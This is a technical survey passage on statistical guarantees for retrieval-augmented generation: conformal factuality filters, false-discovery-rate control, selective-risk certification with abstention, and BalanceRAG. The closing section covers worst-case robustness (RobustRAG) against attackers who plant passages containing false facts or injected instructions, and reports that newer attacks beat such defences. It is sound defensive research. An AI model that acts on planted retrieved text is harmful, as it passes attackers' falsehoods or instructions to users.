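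In later tests, filtering with the same score kept far less text. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied it to a pipeline that searches up to three times per question, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Before filtering, 56–76% of the answers were fully supported. The filter kept 20–60% of the claims at a 90% target and 4–31% at a 95% target, depending on the model and dataset.

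Part of this loss comes from the small calibration sets. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, the conformal rule selects the 30th smallest value, which is the largest. A single answer with a high-scoring error then sets the threshold for every query. A larger calibration set would make the threshold less sensitive to one such answer, although a high target would still require the filter to remove most high-scoring errors.

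The problem persisted with a newer generator, GPT-6 Luna, which Rehman and Yeh (2026) included in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*. They let the model decide whether to search again. At a 95% target, the filter kept 11–43% of the claims across the two models and three datasets. The score also changes slightly in this setting, because a passage found by a follow-up search is scored on its similarity to the follow-up query, not to the user's original question.

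### Small entailment models and large scorers

The scorer runs on every claim of every answer, so the compute it uses matters as well as its accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared two families of scorers. One prompts a language model to rate how likely a claim is to be factual. The other uses a small entailment model to estimate whether the reference text supports the claim, comparing the claim with either the whole text at once or each sentence separately.

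On the FActScore biographies, the entailment model that read the whole text consistently matched or beat the language models. Among the language models, scoring improved with size in the Llama family, showed no consistent trend in the SmolLM2 family, and got worse in the Qwen3 family. Asking for a number worked better than asking for a yes or no, and averaging several ratings helped. Asking the model to reason step by step or to highlight the evidence did not reliably help.

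The table uses Chen and colleagues' estimates of the arithmetic operations needed to process 2,000 tokens, or word pieces.

| Model | Type of scorer | Operations (trillions) | Cost relative to DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Entailment, whole text | 0.49 | 1 |
| RoBERTa | Entailment, sentence by sentence | 1.6 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Language model | 14.4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 32.8 | 67 |

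Chen and colleagues state that DeBERTa needs less than a hundredth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, but their estimates for a single pass differ by a factor of only 29. The discrepancy is probably because their language-model scorers rated each claim five times and averaged the results, which would raise the factor to almost 150. Either way, a team that already has an entailment model has little reason to start with a scorer that needs much more computation.

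The test favoured entailment models in one respect, because the reference text for each biography was the person's Wikipedia page and the scorer always had a relevant source. A real retriever may return passages that support a claim only in combination, or not at all, and a small entailment model may handle these less well. At high targets, filtering with any of the scorers removed most of the true claims, so the choice of scorer matters less there.

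### Limiting the share of unsupported claims

Filters have to delete so many claims partly because a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as a failure. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a milder requirement, which could be, for example, that at least 80% of the retained claims are true in at least 90% of answers, but found that it kept few additional claims. *CiteGuard*, presented at ICML in 2026, relaxes the requirement by controlling the false discovery rate instead.

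A discovery here is a claim that the system shows, with its citation. If the system shows ten claims and two are unsupported, the false discovery proportion is 0.2. If it shows none, the proportion is defined as zero. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this proportion.

For each claim, *CiteGuard* takes "this claim is unsupported" as the null hypothesis and computes a p-value from a score that compares the claim with its evidence. The standard conformal p-value uses a calibration set of unsupported claims. It is

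p = (1 + number of calibration claims scoring at least as high) / (n + 1).

Suppose the team has 199 unsupported calibration claims, and two of them score at least as high as the new claim. The p-value is then 3/200 = 0.015. An unsupported claim exchangeable with the calibration claims would get a p-value this low at most 1.5% of the time.

The system uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to choose which claims to show. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most alpha × k/m, and shows the k claims with the smallest p-values. For example, if five claims have p-values of 0.005, 0.015, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60 and the target alpha is 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third p-value is below its limit and the fourth and fifth are not, so the system shows three claims. A Bonferroni correction would require every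 p-value to be at most 0.02 and would show only two claims, but it would limit the chance of showing any unsupported claim to 10%.

Benjamini and Hochberg's original guarantee requires independent p-values. Conformal p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set, and an unusual calibration set shifts them all in the same direction. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that the guarantee still holds under this kind of positive dependence. However, the proof assumes that the new examples are independent of each other, and claims from one answer often are not, since a generator that misreads a passage may produce several related errors. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which *CiteGuard* also offers, works under any dependence but uses stricter limits. With five claims, it divides each limit by about 2.28 and would show two claims in the example.

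On Natural Questions and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, 28–31% of the claims from ordinary RAG were unsupported. With a 10% target, *CiteGuard* reduced this to below 10% of the claims it showed and kept 86–92% of the supported ones. If 30 of 100 claims were unsupported, *CiteGuard* would show 60 to 64 supported claims and at most about seven unsupported ones. This retention rate is far better than that of the conformal factuality filters, but *CiteGuard*'s guarantee is weaker and the datasets differ.

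The paper's summary for lay readers gives the reduced share as about 10%, which is higher than the theory suggests. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* shows that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure holds the false discovery rate to alpha times the proportion of true null hypotheses. With 30% of claims unsupported, this would be 3%. A measured rate near 10% could mean that *CiteGuard* relaxes the limits because many claims are supported, or that dependence or a mismatch with the calibration claims made the p-values too small.

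Suppose a pipeline produces 100 answers with ten claims each. A 90% conformal factuality guarantee allows about ten answers to contain unsupported claims. A 10% false discovery rate allows 100 unsupported claims out of 1,000, which could mean one in every answer. The false discovery rate guarantee may be acceptable to a journalist who checks each citation before using it, but conformal factuality would better serve a patient who acts on the whole answer.

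Conformal factuality does not limit the share of unsupported claims either. In Rehman and Yeh's multi-hop test on Natural Questions, 96.4% of GPT-4o-mini's filtered answers met the all-supported standard at a 95% target, but only 82.1% of the remaining claims were supported. Most of the answers were empty and counted as successes, a problem discussed in a later section on metrics. The false discovery rate treats empty answers the same way, so a developer using either guarantee should also report how many answers still contain text.

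### Missing facts and rewritten sentences

A filter can remove errors but cannot supply a fact that the generator left out. In the earlier Sunrise Holidays example, a filter could keep or delete the reply that the booking platform "is not specified", but the user would not learn about the platform either way. The omission has to be fixed in retrieval or generation.

Deleting text can also make an answer more misleading. The Tylenol answer included a warning that high doses can damage the liver, especially with alcohol. If the filter deleted this warning and kept the statement that a small amount of alcohol is usually safe, every remaining claim would be true, but the answer would be more dangerous. The guarantee does not cover such omissions because the loss counts only false claims.

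Annotators label individual claims, but the user reads a paragraph that a language model has written from the claims that passed the filter. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that this model neither adds nor removes any claim. The model could break this assumption by joining two true claims, such as "the patient took the new drug" and "the rash cleared", into "the rash cleared because the patient took the new drug". Both original claims passed the filter, but nobody scored or labelled the causal claim.

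Their theorem can cover the rewritten text if annotators judge the rewritten answer at each possible threshold instead of the separate claims. For a five-claim answer, they would have to check up to five paragraphs containing one to five claims, for a total of up to 15 claims instead of five. The rewriting model would also have to stay the same after calibration. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the retained claims alongside the paragraph so that users can check the rewriting themselves, which requires less annotation.

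## Answering only when the error rate can be certified

The filters in the previous section shorten an answer until the remaining claims are probably right. A system can instead withhold a doubtful answer altogether and pass the query to a member of staff. To decide, it gives each answer a confidence score s, such as the share of ten sampled answers that agree with it, and answers only if s reaches a threshold λ. The certificate then concerns the selective risk,

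R(λ) = E[ loss × A(λ) ] / P( A(λ) = 1 ),

where A(λ) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. The denominator is the acceptance rate.

### Why selective risk is hard to bound

A bound on selective risk uses only the calibration examples that pass the threshold, whereas a bound on average risk uses all of them. Raising the threshold to get more reliable answers therefore leaves fewer examples to show that the answers are reliable. The table gives the largest number of errors the exact binomial test allows with a target risk of 10% and delta = 0.1.

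| Accepted calibration answers | Most errors allowed | Highest observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 8% |
| 200 | 14 | 7% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 22 | 0 | 0% |

Selective risk can also rise with the threshold, as in the earlier example where a stricter threshold raised the error rate from 8% to 15%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* explains this by rewriting the requirement. As long as the system answers some queries, its selective risk is at most alpha exactly when the average of

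A(λ) × (loss − alpha)

over all queries is at most zero. With a 10% target, each accepted wrong answer adds 0.9 to the total, each accepted correct answer subtracts 0.1, and each abstention adds nothing. Raising the threshold lowers the total if it removes a wrong answer and increases it if it removes a correct one. The loss is therefore not monotone, and the finite-sample proof of conformal risk control does not cover it.

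*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* uses fixed-sequence testing, which does not need a monotone loss, to scan the thresholds from strictest to loosest. But the scan begins at the threshold with the fewest accepted answers. Under the exact binomial test, if that threshold accepts 22 answers, one error among them ends the scan with no certificate. Starting with 38 accepted answers would allow one error. A team may use the scores to choose the starting point, as long as it does not look at which answers are correct.

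### How often a system must abstain

Before calibrating anything, a team can work out a minimum abstention rate from its pipeline's base risk μ, the average loss if the system answered every query. Let p be the acceptance rate, and suppose the selective risk really is at most alpha. The answered queries then contribute at most alpha × p to μ. The withheld queries make up a share 1 − p and contribute at most 1 − p, because no loss exceeds 1. Therefore

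μ ≤ alpha × p + (1 − p),

which rearranges to

1 − p ≥ (μ − alpha) / (1 − alpha).

With a base risk of 0.30 and a target of 0.10, the system must abstain on at least 0.20/0.90, or 22%, of queries. Out of 1,000 queries, 300 would get a wrong answer. Withholding 200 of those wrong answers still leaves 100 errors among 800 answers, or 12.5%. Withholding 222 leaves 78 errors among 778 answers, or about 10%.

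The system reaches this floor only if every answer it withholds is wrong. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the error rate among accepted answers stays at 30% at every threshold, and the only valid policy is to abstain on everything. Real scores fall between these two cases. A better score or a larger calibration set can bring a system closer to the floor but not below it.

Graded losses can raise the minimum further. If the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target alpha is 0.25, the formula gives 33%, but even a perfect ranking would have to withhold half of the answers, because the average loss among the best half is 0.25. The minimum also rises if no loss can exceed some maximum M below 1, because each withheld answer then removes less loss and the denominator becomes M − alpha.

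In practice, the team has to estimate μ. If 300 of 1,000 held-out answers are wrong, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence lowers the floor from 22% to about 18%.

A better pipeline lowers the floor. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* measured base risks of 0.55 for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and 0.27 for one with 72 billion. With a 10% target, the floor falls from 50% to 19%. Retrieval can also lower the floor. *BalanceRAG* found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 32.0% of Natural Questions incorrectly without retrieval and 14.8% with it, which lowers the floor from 24% to 5% at the same target. Current models are much stronger than those used in both studies, so their floors on these questions would probably be lower.

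### Testing by betting

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* adds a betting-based test to the bounds described earlier. The test keeps track of an imaginary wealth that starts at 1. Before each accepted calibration answer's label appears, it chooses a stake κ between 0 and 0.5. It then multiplies the wealth by

1 + κ × (alpha − loss).

With a 10% target and a stake of 0.5, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. If the true selective risk is exactly 10%, the expected factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. If the risk is higher, the expected factor is below 1. In both cases, Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/delta is at most delta. With delta = 0.1, the team certifies the threshold if the wealth reaches 10.

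The earlier pipeline made 35 errors in 500 answers. With a stake of one third throughout, the wealth ends at about 16 and the pipeline passes. With a stake of 0.5, each error reduces the wealth more, and it ends at only 5.8. Nobody knows the best stake beforehand, so the test sets each stake from the average loss so far. This makes the result depend on the order of the answers. The test therefore runs through 22 orders fixed in advance and uses the lowest final wealth, to guard against a lucky order.

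The study compared bounds on 716 configurations, each a combination of model, dataset, confidence score and target level. It used six open models and eight datasets covering question answering, classification, and the extraction of entities and structured records. None of the tasks involved a retrieval pipeline. The targets ranged from 5% to 20%, with delta = 0.1. The last column below counts the certified configurations whose test error exceeded the target, pooled over five random splits.

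| Bound | Certified, out of 716 | Exceeded the target on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 1 of 261 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | 1 of 361 |
| Betting | 80 | 1 of 409 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 94 | 6 of 479 |

Hoeffding–Bentkus certified the most, and its 1.3% rate of excesses is far below delta. The paper mentions it only in passing and recommends the betting test, which had fewer excesses. This seems too cautious for a user who has already accepted a 10% failure probability. Part of the betting test's lead over Hoeffding's bound comes from the study's use of ln(2/delta) in Hoeffding's bound, when a one-sided certificate needs only ln(1/delta).

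The betting test helped most when labels were scarce. With 10% of the data for calibration, it certified 4.2% of configurations, compared with 1.9% for Bernstein and 1.1% for Hoeffding. At looser targets, the order changed. With a 30% target, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 configurations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. Bernstein certified the fewest because the fixed last term in its bound outweighs its advantage when losses vary a lot.

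Whether a configuration could be certified depended more on the task than on the choice of bound. Among the 628 configurations with high-variance losses, the betting bound certified eight and the Hoeffding bound certified four. Nearly all the certificates came from the other 88 configurations, where the losses varied little.

For right-or-wrong losses and a calibration set of fixed size, the exact binomial test can be more sensitive than this version of the betting test. To certify a 10% target, the binomial test needs 22 correct answers in a row, while the betting test needs 49 because it stakes nothing on the first answer and at most 0.5 on each later one.

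### Checking the certificate as labels arrive

The betting test lets a team check the result after every new label and stop whenever it likes, provided it bets on the labels in a single sequence as they arrive. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of a false certificate over the whole history of the wealth, a guarantee statisticians call anytime-valid. If a team instead repeats the exact binomial test after every label and stops at the first pass, each test has a 10% chance of a false certificate, and the chances accumulate. If the true risk were exactly 10%, the team would eventually get a pass by waiting long enough.

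*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies this idea to a model that keeps changing after deployment. In its example, a hospital retrains its clinical assistant every week, and a contract requires that an automatic checker flag no more than 5% of the released answers. The system keeps a separate wealth for each of 15 thresholds and updates it whenever an answer would pass that threshold. It then releases answers using the loosest threshold whose wealth is high enough, with a Bonferroni correction for the 15 thresholds.

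Computing the wealth for a loose threshold requires labels even for answers that the current, stricter threshold withholds. An automatic checker can supply these labels, but users cannot, because they never see the withheld answers.

The theorem guarantees less than the hospital's contract requires. It bounds the share of flagged answers by the 5% target plus a margin that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of released answers. This bound holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − 2 × delta, but a cluster of early failures could push the share above 5% without violating it. The theorem also assumes that the failure rate never falls as the threshold loosens, and it adds a further allowance to the bound if failure rates drift between updates.

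### BalanceRAG

Retrieval takes time and sometimes causes the model to get a question wrong that it would have got right alone. *BalanceRAG* therefore tries the model alone first and returns its answer if the uncertainty is at most t₁. Otherwise, it retrieves four documents, generates a second answer and returns that one if its uncertainty is at most t₂. If both checks fail, it abstains. By default, the uncertainty is semantic entropy, which the system computes by sampling 20 answers, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring how evenly the samples spread across the groups.

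A simple method is to calibrate the two thresholds one stage at a time. The team divides delta in half, finds a t₁ that keeps the error rate of the model-only answers below alpha, then does the same for t₂ on the remaining queries. This method is stricter than necessary. If the system gives 200 answers from the model alone with a 13% error rate and 800 with retrieval at 8%, its overall error rate of 9% meets a 10% target, but the first stage fails it.

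BalanceRAG instead tests pairs of thresholds. It lays the candidate pairs out on a grid and, for each pair, counts the accepted calibration answers M and the wrong ones among them K. The p-value is

P( Bin(M, alpha) ≤ K ),

the same exact binomial test as before, applied to the accepted answers from both branches together.

A grid may contain hundreds of pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would leave each with a tiny share of delta, the error budget. BalanceRAG concentrates the budget where it is likely to be useful. It uses 40% of the calibration examples to find a starting pair that accepts many answers and appears to meet the target, and assigns all of delta to that pair. If the pair's p-value on the other 60% is at most delta, the method certifies it and transfers its budget to two neighbours, one with a slightly looser t₁ and one with a slightly looser t₂. The method does the same with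 the budget of each neighbour it certifies.

With delta = 0.1, the two neighbours get 0.05 each. If both pass and divide their budgets evenly, the three pairs in the next diagonal row get 0.025, 0.05 and 0.025, because the middle one receives a share from both neighbours. The default version adjusts the division so that each of the three gets 0.033. When no remaining pair passes, the system uses the certified pair that accepts the most calibration answers.

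This procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below delta. If every pair that truly meets the target had passed and its budget had been transferred, the bad pairs, which miss the target, would have budgets totaling at most delta. The first false certificate can occur only if the p-value of some bad pair falls below the budget it would have in this case. For each bad pair, the probability of this is at most that budget, so the probability of any false certificate is at most delta.

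If the starting pair fails, no other pair has any budget and the method certifies nothing. This may be why BalanceRAG found no usable thresholds for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA with a 10% target, although a version that always used retrieval found some.

### Results against simpler versions

The experiments repeated the calibration over 100 random splits with delta = 0.1. The table gives the average number of correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B returned on the test half of each dataset. "None" means the method found no usable thresholds.

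| Dataset and target | Test questions | Model only | Retrieval only | Stage by stage | BalanceRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 11% | About 3,180 | 1,780 | 2,036 | 1,849 | 2,288 |
| SQuAD v2, 11% | About 2,100 | None | 1,803 | None | 1,784 |
| SQuAD v2, 15% | About 2,100 | 211 | 1,853 | 1,837 | 1,843 |
| Natural Questions, 15% | About 900 | 158 | 734 | 698 | 709 |

BalanceRAG clearly did best on TriviaQA, where the model could answer many questions without retrieval. On the other two datasets, always using retrieval was slightly better. The model alone was wrong on about 32% of the questions in each, so trying it first helped little. The document collection consisted of the dataset's own evidence passages, which also made retrieval easier than it would be in most companies.

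The "none" reported for the stage-by-stage method on SQuAD v2 probably understates its performance. In the paper's pseudocode, if no model-only threshold passes, every query goes on to the retrieval stage. The result should then be close to the retrieval-only figure, with half the delta. The experiments seem to have counted a failure of the first stage as a failure of the whole method.

*BalanceRAG* separately compares its budget-passing method with Bonferroni over 500 splits, again with Llama-3.1-8B. With a 10% target error rate, Bonferroni accepted 51.9% of queries and never exceeded the target on the test half. The budget-passing method accepted 71.8% and stayed within the target in 94.2% of splits, so it failed less often than delta allows. When the researchers chose the pair that accepted the most queries while keeping the calibration error rate below 10%, the system accepted 81.2% but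 met the target in only 40.2% of splits.

BalanceRAG can also limit how often the system retrieves. Each pair gets a second p-value for the retrieval rate, and the method certifies the pair only if the larger of the two p-values passes. On TriviaQA with a 15% error target and no limit on retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B answered 40% of queries with retrieval and returned 2,727 correct answers. With a 20% limit, it answered 17% with retrieval and returned 2,599 correct answers. The reported savings in tokens and memory don't count the uncertainty scores, which require 20 extra samples from the first branch and another 20 whenever the system retrieves. A team that only wants to reduce its computing bill would need a score that takes less computation.

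These results depend heavily on what counts as correct. By default, an answer is correct if a model rates its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or more. By this measure, retrieval reduced Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 14.8%. When a judge model labelled the same answers, retrieval increased the error rate from 12.8% to 26.9%. BalanceRAG can recalibrate to either set of labels, but the choice of labels would determine whether retrieval appears to help or harm.

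### Certifying with private data from several parties

A single hospital may have too few labelled answers to certify a threshold, and privacy rules may prevent several hospitals from pooling theirs. *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes Fed-SRC for this situation. Each party sorts its labelled answers into bins by confidence score. For each bin, it releases only the number of answers and the sum of their losses, with random noise added to both. The noise is there to satisfy differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one record can change what the party releases. The parameter epsilon sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy and more noise.

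A central server adds up the bins above each threshold and then estimates the average of A(λ) × (loss − alpha), the quantity introduced at the start of this section. The server certifies a threshold if an upper bound on this average is at most zero and a lower bound on the acceptance rate is at least 5%. The second condition prevents the server from certifying a system that answers almost nothing.

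The bounds hold for all thresholds and all rounds of data collection at once, with a total failure probability of 5%, split equally between sampling error and privacy noise. The server can therefore check the result after every round, choose which party to ask next and stop at any time. But it must choose the next party and the size of the next batch before seeing that batch.

The upper bound also includes an allowance for any difference between the calibration data and future queries. Suppose one hospital supplies 70% of the calibration data but only 50% of future queries, and a second hospital supplies the rest of both. The allowance is then 0.2. With a 10% target, the average cannot fall below −0.1, so even a flawless system could not be certified. The parties would first have to bring the mix of calibration data closer to the mix of future queries.

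### Why a valid method may certify nothing

Fed-SRC did not certify its main target error rate of 10% in any experiment. With a looser target of 20%, it certified a threshold in all 200 trials without privacy noise on the question-answering part of HaluEval, where half of the answers are deliberate fabrications. It did so in 183 trials at epsilon = 8, in 11 at epsilon = 4 and in none at stronger privacy levels. It never certified the 20% target on RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs labelled for unsupported content.

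The bounds held in every trial, so the method was valid. But a certificate requires enough evidence that the answers are good, as well as good answers. In the HaluEval trials without noise, the thresholds certified for the 20% target accepted 14.0% of the answers, and only 6.9% of those were wrong in the calibration population. These thresholds also met the 10% target, but Fed-SRC could not certify this. Certification requires showing that an average is below zero. That average was about 0.14 × (0.069 − 0.20) = −0.018 for the 20% target, but only −0.004 for the 10% target. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so establishing the smaller margin would take about 18 times as many. The successful trials used about 19,000 calibration draws on average, and the experiment allowed at most 30,000.

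Khosravi and Huo give a lower limit on the average number of accepted, labelled answers that any sequential test needs. With a 10% target and delta = 0.1, their formula gives about 105 answers if the true selective risk is 5% and about 740 if it is 8%. A system that accepts one query in five would need five times as many labelled queries.

The score used to decide which answers to accept also matters. Half of the answers in HaluEval are wrong, so the abstention floor for a 20% target is 37.5%, and a perfect score could have allowed 62.5% of the answers to be accepted. Fed-SRC mainly used "information lift", which measures how much the retrieved text raises the probability of the answer. Lift shows whether the text influenced the model, but an answer based on a misread passage can still have a high lift. On RAGTruth question answering at epsilon = 4, information lift led to a certificate in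 2 of 200 trials, while a score based on the model's internal signals led to one in all 200. These trials used a 30% target, which the researchers tried only after the first two targets had failed.

Methods that ignore the privacy noise certify more often, but their guarantees no longer hold. When the researchers gave the noisy counts to several methods designed for exact data, the bounds failed in 146 to 198 of 200 trials at each method's worst setting.

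The successful Fed-SRC certificates apply only to a fixed pool of 480 distinct HaluEval answers and provide little evidence about new questions. The 19,000 draws all came from this pool, so each answer appeared about 40 times. The privacy guarantee covers a single draw, so a person whose record appears 40 times gets much weaker protection. A real deployment would need thousands of fresh labels or tighter bounds.

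### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

All the certificates so far in this section are finite-sample guarantees, which hold for the number of calibration examples the team has. An asymptotic guarantee is weaker because it describes only what happens as that number grows without limit. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* uses this weaker guarantee in order to answer more queries.

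Its method averages A(λ) × (loss − alpha) over the calibration set at each threshold, then replaces each average with the highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. This prevents it from choosing a loose threshold that meets the target only by luck while a stricter one misses it. The method then adds a correction of (1 − alpha)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples, and chooses the loosest threshold at which the total is at most zero. As n grows, the expected selective risk approaches a value no higher than alpha, provided the acceptance rate does not shrink to zero. Like conformal risk control, the method has no delta.

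As printed, the rule would never accept an answer at a 15% target unless at least six tied for the top score. Without ties, the strictest threshold accepts a single answer, so its average is at best −alpha/n, or −0.15/n. Adding the correction of about 0.85/n brings the total above zero. Each looser threshold is assigned the highest value so far, so its total is above zero too. The experiments must have used a somewhat different rule, perhaps one that ignores thresholds with very few accepted answers.

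In those experiments, two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answered conversational and medical questions without a retriever. The table gives the ranges across the four combinations of model and dataset, with a 15% target and 100 random splits.

| Method | Queries accepted | Error rate among answers | Splits above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound | 30–49% | 10.2–11.1% | 0–1% |
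| Exact binomial bound | 35–55% | 11.6–12.6% | 1–3% |
| Asymptotic method | 43–62% | 13.7–14.5% | 7–14% |

The asymptotic method accepted about seven percentage points more queries than the exact bound, but it exceeded the target several times as often. Part of the difference comes from delta, which was set to 0.05 for the two bounds. A team that can tolerate a 10% failure probability could set delta to 0.1 and accept some of those additional queries while keeping a finite-sample guarantee.

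The asymptotic method exceeded the target more often with small calibration sets. On the conversational questions, it did so in 26% of splits with 100 calibration examples and in 12% with 1,500. The theorem does not specify how many examples are enough. Applying the earlier repair for non-monotone losses to each example's loss restores the finite-sample guarantee, but in the study the system then accepted only 13% of the conversational questions and 19% of the medical ones.

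## Worst-case proofs against planted documents

All the calibration methods covered so far assume that future queries and documents resemble those in the calibration set. Someone who plants a document can break this assumption. Suppose a shop certifies its assistant in March, and in April a fraudster gets a page with a false refund address into the document collection. The March data contain no such page, so they cannot be used to predict how the assistant will respond to it. A worst-case proof instead shows that the answer to one fixed query stays correct whatever the attacker writes.

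### The attacker's budget

Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the system and controls the text and rank of up to k' of the k passages that reach the generator. In an injection attack, the planted passages push the lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the top k. If one of ten passages is planted, the nine highest-ranked genuine passages remain in their original order. In a modification attack, the attacker rewrites existing passages, which may include the one with the best evidence.

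The budget counts only passages that reach the generator, however many pages the attacker has published. Xiang and colleagues argue that k' is usually small in web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control several of the top results. This seems reasonable for a search engine with good spam defences, but less so for a company wiki that every employee can edit.

For a query with reference answer a and a quality score M, the guarantee is

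M(answer under attack, a) ≥ τ for every attack within the budget.

For a factual question, τ is either 1 or 0, and its average over a test set is the certified accuracy. The model always picks the most probable next token, so the guarantee needs no failure probability.

No such defence can protect a query when planted passages outnumber the genuine ones that contain the answer, because even a careful human reader could not tell from the passages alone which are correct.

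### Why surviving known attacks is not enough

A developer could instead run every published attack against a system and report how many succeed. This measures only the system's resistance to those attacks, and a later attacker may write a better one. Xiang and colleagues note that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, have repeatedly broken defences that had looked robust.

Their own system, RobustRAG, is an example. The attacker's answer appeared for at most 15% of queries under two known attacks, one that plants instructions to the model and one that plants false facts. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports that a newer attack succeeded on 20% to 43% of its targets against a defence of the same design. This shows that the 15% figure was a poor guide to how well the design would resist new attacks. It does not contradict RobustRAG's proofs, which cover only some of the queries.

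A proof has to cover infinitely many possible passages, so nobody can check them one by one. RobustRAG makes the problem finite by limiting how much any single passage can affect the answer.

### Answering from each passage separately

An ordinary pipeline puts all ten retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single planted passage can change how the model treats the other nine. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, so one planted passage can corrupt only one of the ten answers. It then combines the answers.

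The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote, which suits multiple-choice questions. Suppose one of the ten passages is planted and the nine genuine ones split 6 to 3 in favour of the correct option. Whatever its content, the planted passage produces only one vote, so the runner-up can reach at most four votes. The correct option still wins, and the proof succeeds. If the genuine votes split 5 to 4, the planted passage can force a tie, and the proof fails. In general, the winner's lead among the genuine votes must be greater than k'.

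Each additional planted passage adds a hostile vote and removes a genuine one. With two planted passages, only eight genuine votes remain. If the passage that drops out had voted for the correct option, the 6–3 split becomes 5–3, and the two planted votes can erase that lead.

Reading passages one at a time can fail when the answer depends on several of them. RobustRAG can therefore put neighbouring passages into groups and collect one answer per group. With groups of three, ten passages form four groups, and one planted passage corrupts one of them. The three genuine groups must then all agree, since a 2–1 split gives a lead of only one. In one test, groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss in ordinary accuracy but lowered the certified accuracy.

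Grouping only partly solves this problem. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) argues that isolation fails on questions that require reasoning over several documents. The earlier query about two companies' financing is an example if each passage covers only one company and the passages are in different groups. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a query into simpler questions and applying RobustRAG to each, but did not test this.

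### The keyword certificate

A plain vote does not work for free-text answers, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It keeps the keywords that reach a threshold, then asks the model to answer the query from these keywords alone. For short answers, the threshold is either three or 20% of the number of passages that produced an answer other than "I don't know", whichever is smaller.

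Suppose all nine genuine passages and one planted passage produce an answer to the question about the highest mountain. The threshold is then two.

| Keyword | Genuine answers that contain it | Count after the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 7 | 7 or 8 | Always kept |
| Himalayas | 2 | 2 or 3 | Always kept |
| Nepal | 1 | 1 or 2 | Attacker's choice |
| Fuji | 0 | 0 or 1 | Never kept |

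The attacker can therefore produce only two keyword lists, one with "Nepal" and one without it. The certification procedure runs the model on both and gives the query a τ of 1 if both answers are correct. It repeats the analysis for a planted passage that leads to "I don't know", since this lowers the threshold slightly. Each further keyword that the attacker controls doubles the number of lists. With more than 15 such keywords there would be over 32,768 lists, so the procedure sets τ to 0 without checking them.

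The procedure as printed can wrongly certify some queries. If only four of the nine genuine passages produce an answer, the planted passage brings the total to five and the threshold falls to one. "Fuji" would then meet the threshold with a single mention, and the procedure would miss it because it checks only keywords from the genuine answers. The theorem holds only if the procedure treats such queries as uncertified. This rule is easy to add, but it matters because many retrieved passages do not contain an answer.

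### The decoding certificate

Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a biography of several paragraphs, so the other version of RobustRAG combines the passages while the model is writing. At each step, the model computes the probability of every next token from each passage separately, and the system adds these probabilities across passages. If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold η, the system writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token the model would choose without any passages, which the attacker cannot influence.

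A probability is never more than 1, so k' planted passages can add at most k' to any token's total. Let A and B be the totals of the top two tokens over the genuine passages. There are four cases.

| Lead A − B among genuine passages | Next token under attack | Range if η = 4 and k' = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Above η + k' | Always the leading token | Above 5 |
| Above abs(η − k'), up to η + k' | The leading token or the no-retrieval token | Above 3, up to 5 |
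| Above 0, up to η − k' | Always the no-retrieval token | Above 0, up to 3 |
| Anything else | Possibly any token, so the proof fails | An exact tie |

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to 0. The two middle rows are then empty, and the proof succeeds only if the leading token is ahead by more than k' at every step. For biographies, they set η to 1 or 4, which almost rules out the last row. But the system then takes more of its text from the model's memory, so the proof may succeed for a poor biography.

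Whenever the lead falls in the second row, the attacker can choose between two tokens, and the procedure has to follow both. This can produce more than 1,000 possible biographies, which would be expensive to score with a judge model. In some experiments, Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100 and reported the lowest score. The worst biography may be outside the sample, so these figures are estimates rather than proven bounds.

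### What RobustRAG certified

The main experiments used one planted passage among ten, with 100 queries from each question-answering dataset and 50 biographies. RealtimeQA contains questions about current events. GPT-3.5 scored each biography from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference written by GPT-4.

| Task and way of combining | Mistral-7B, no attack | Mistral-7B, certified | Llama-2-7B, no attack | Llama-2-7B, certified |
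|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA multiple choice, vote | 81% | 71% | 78% | 69% |
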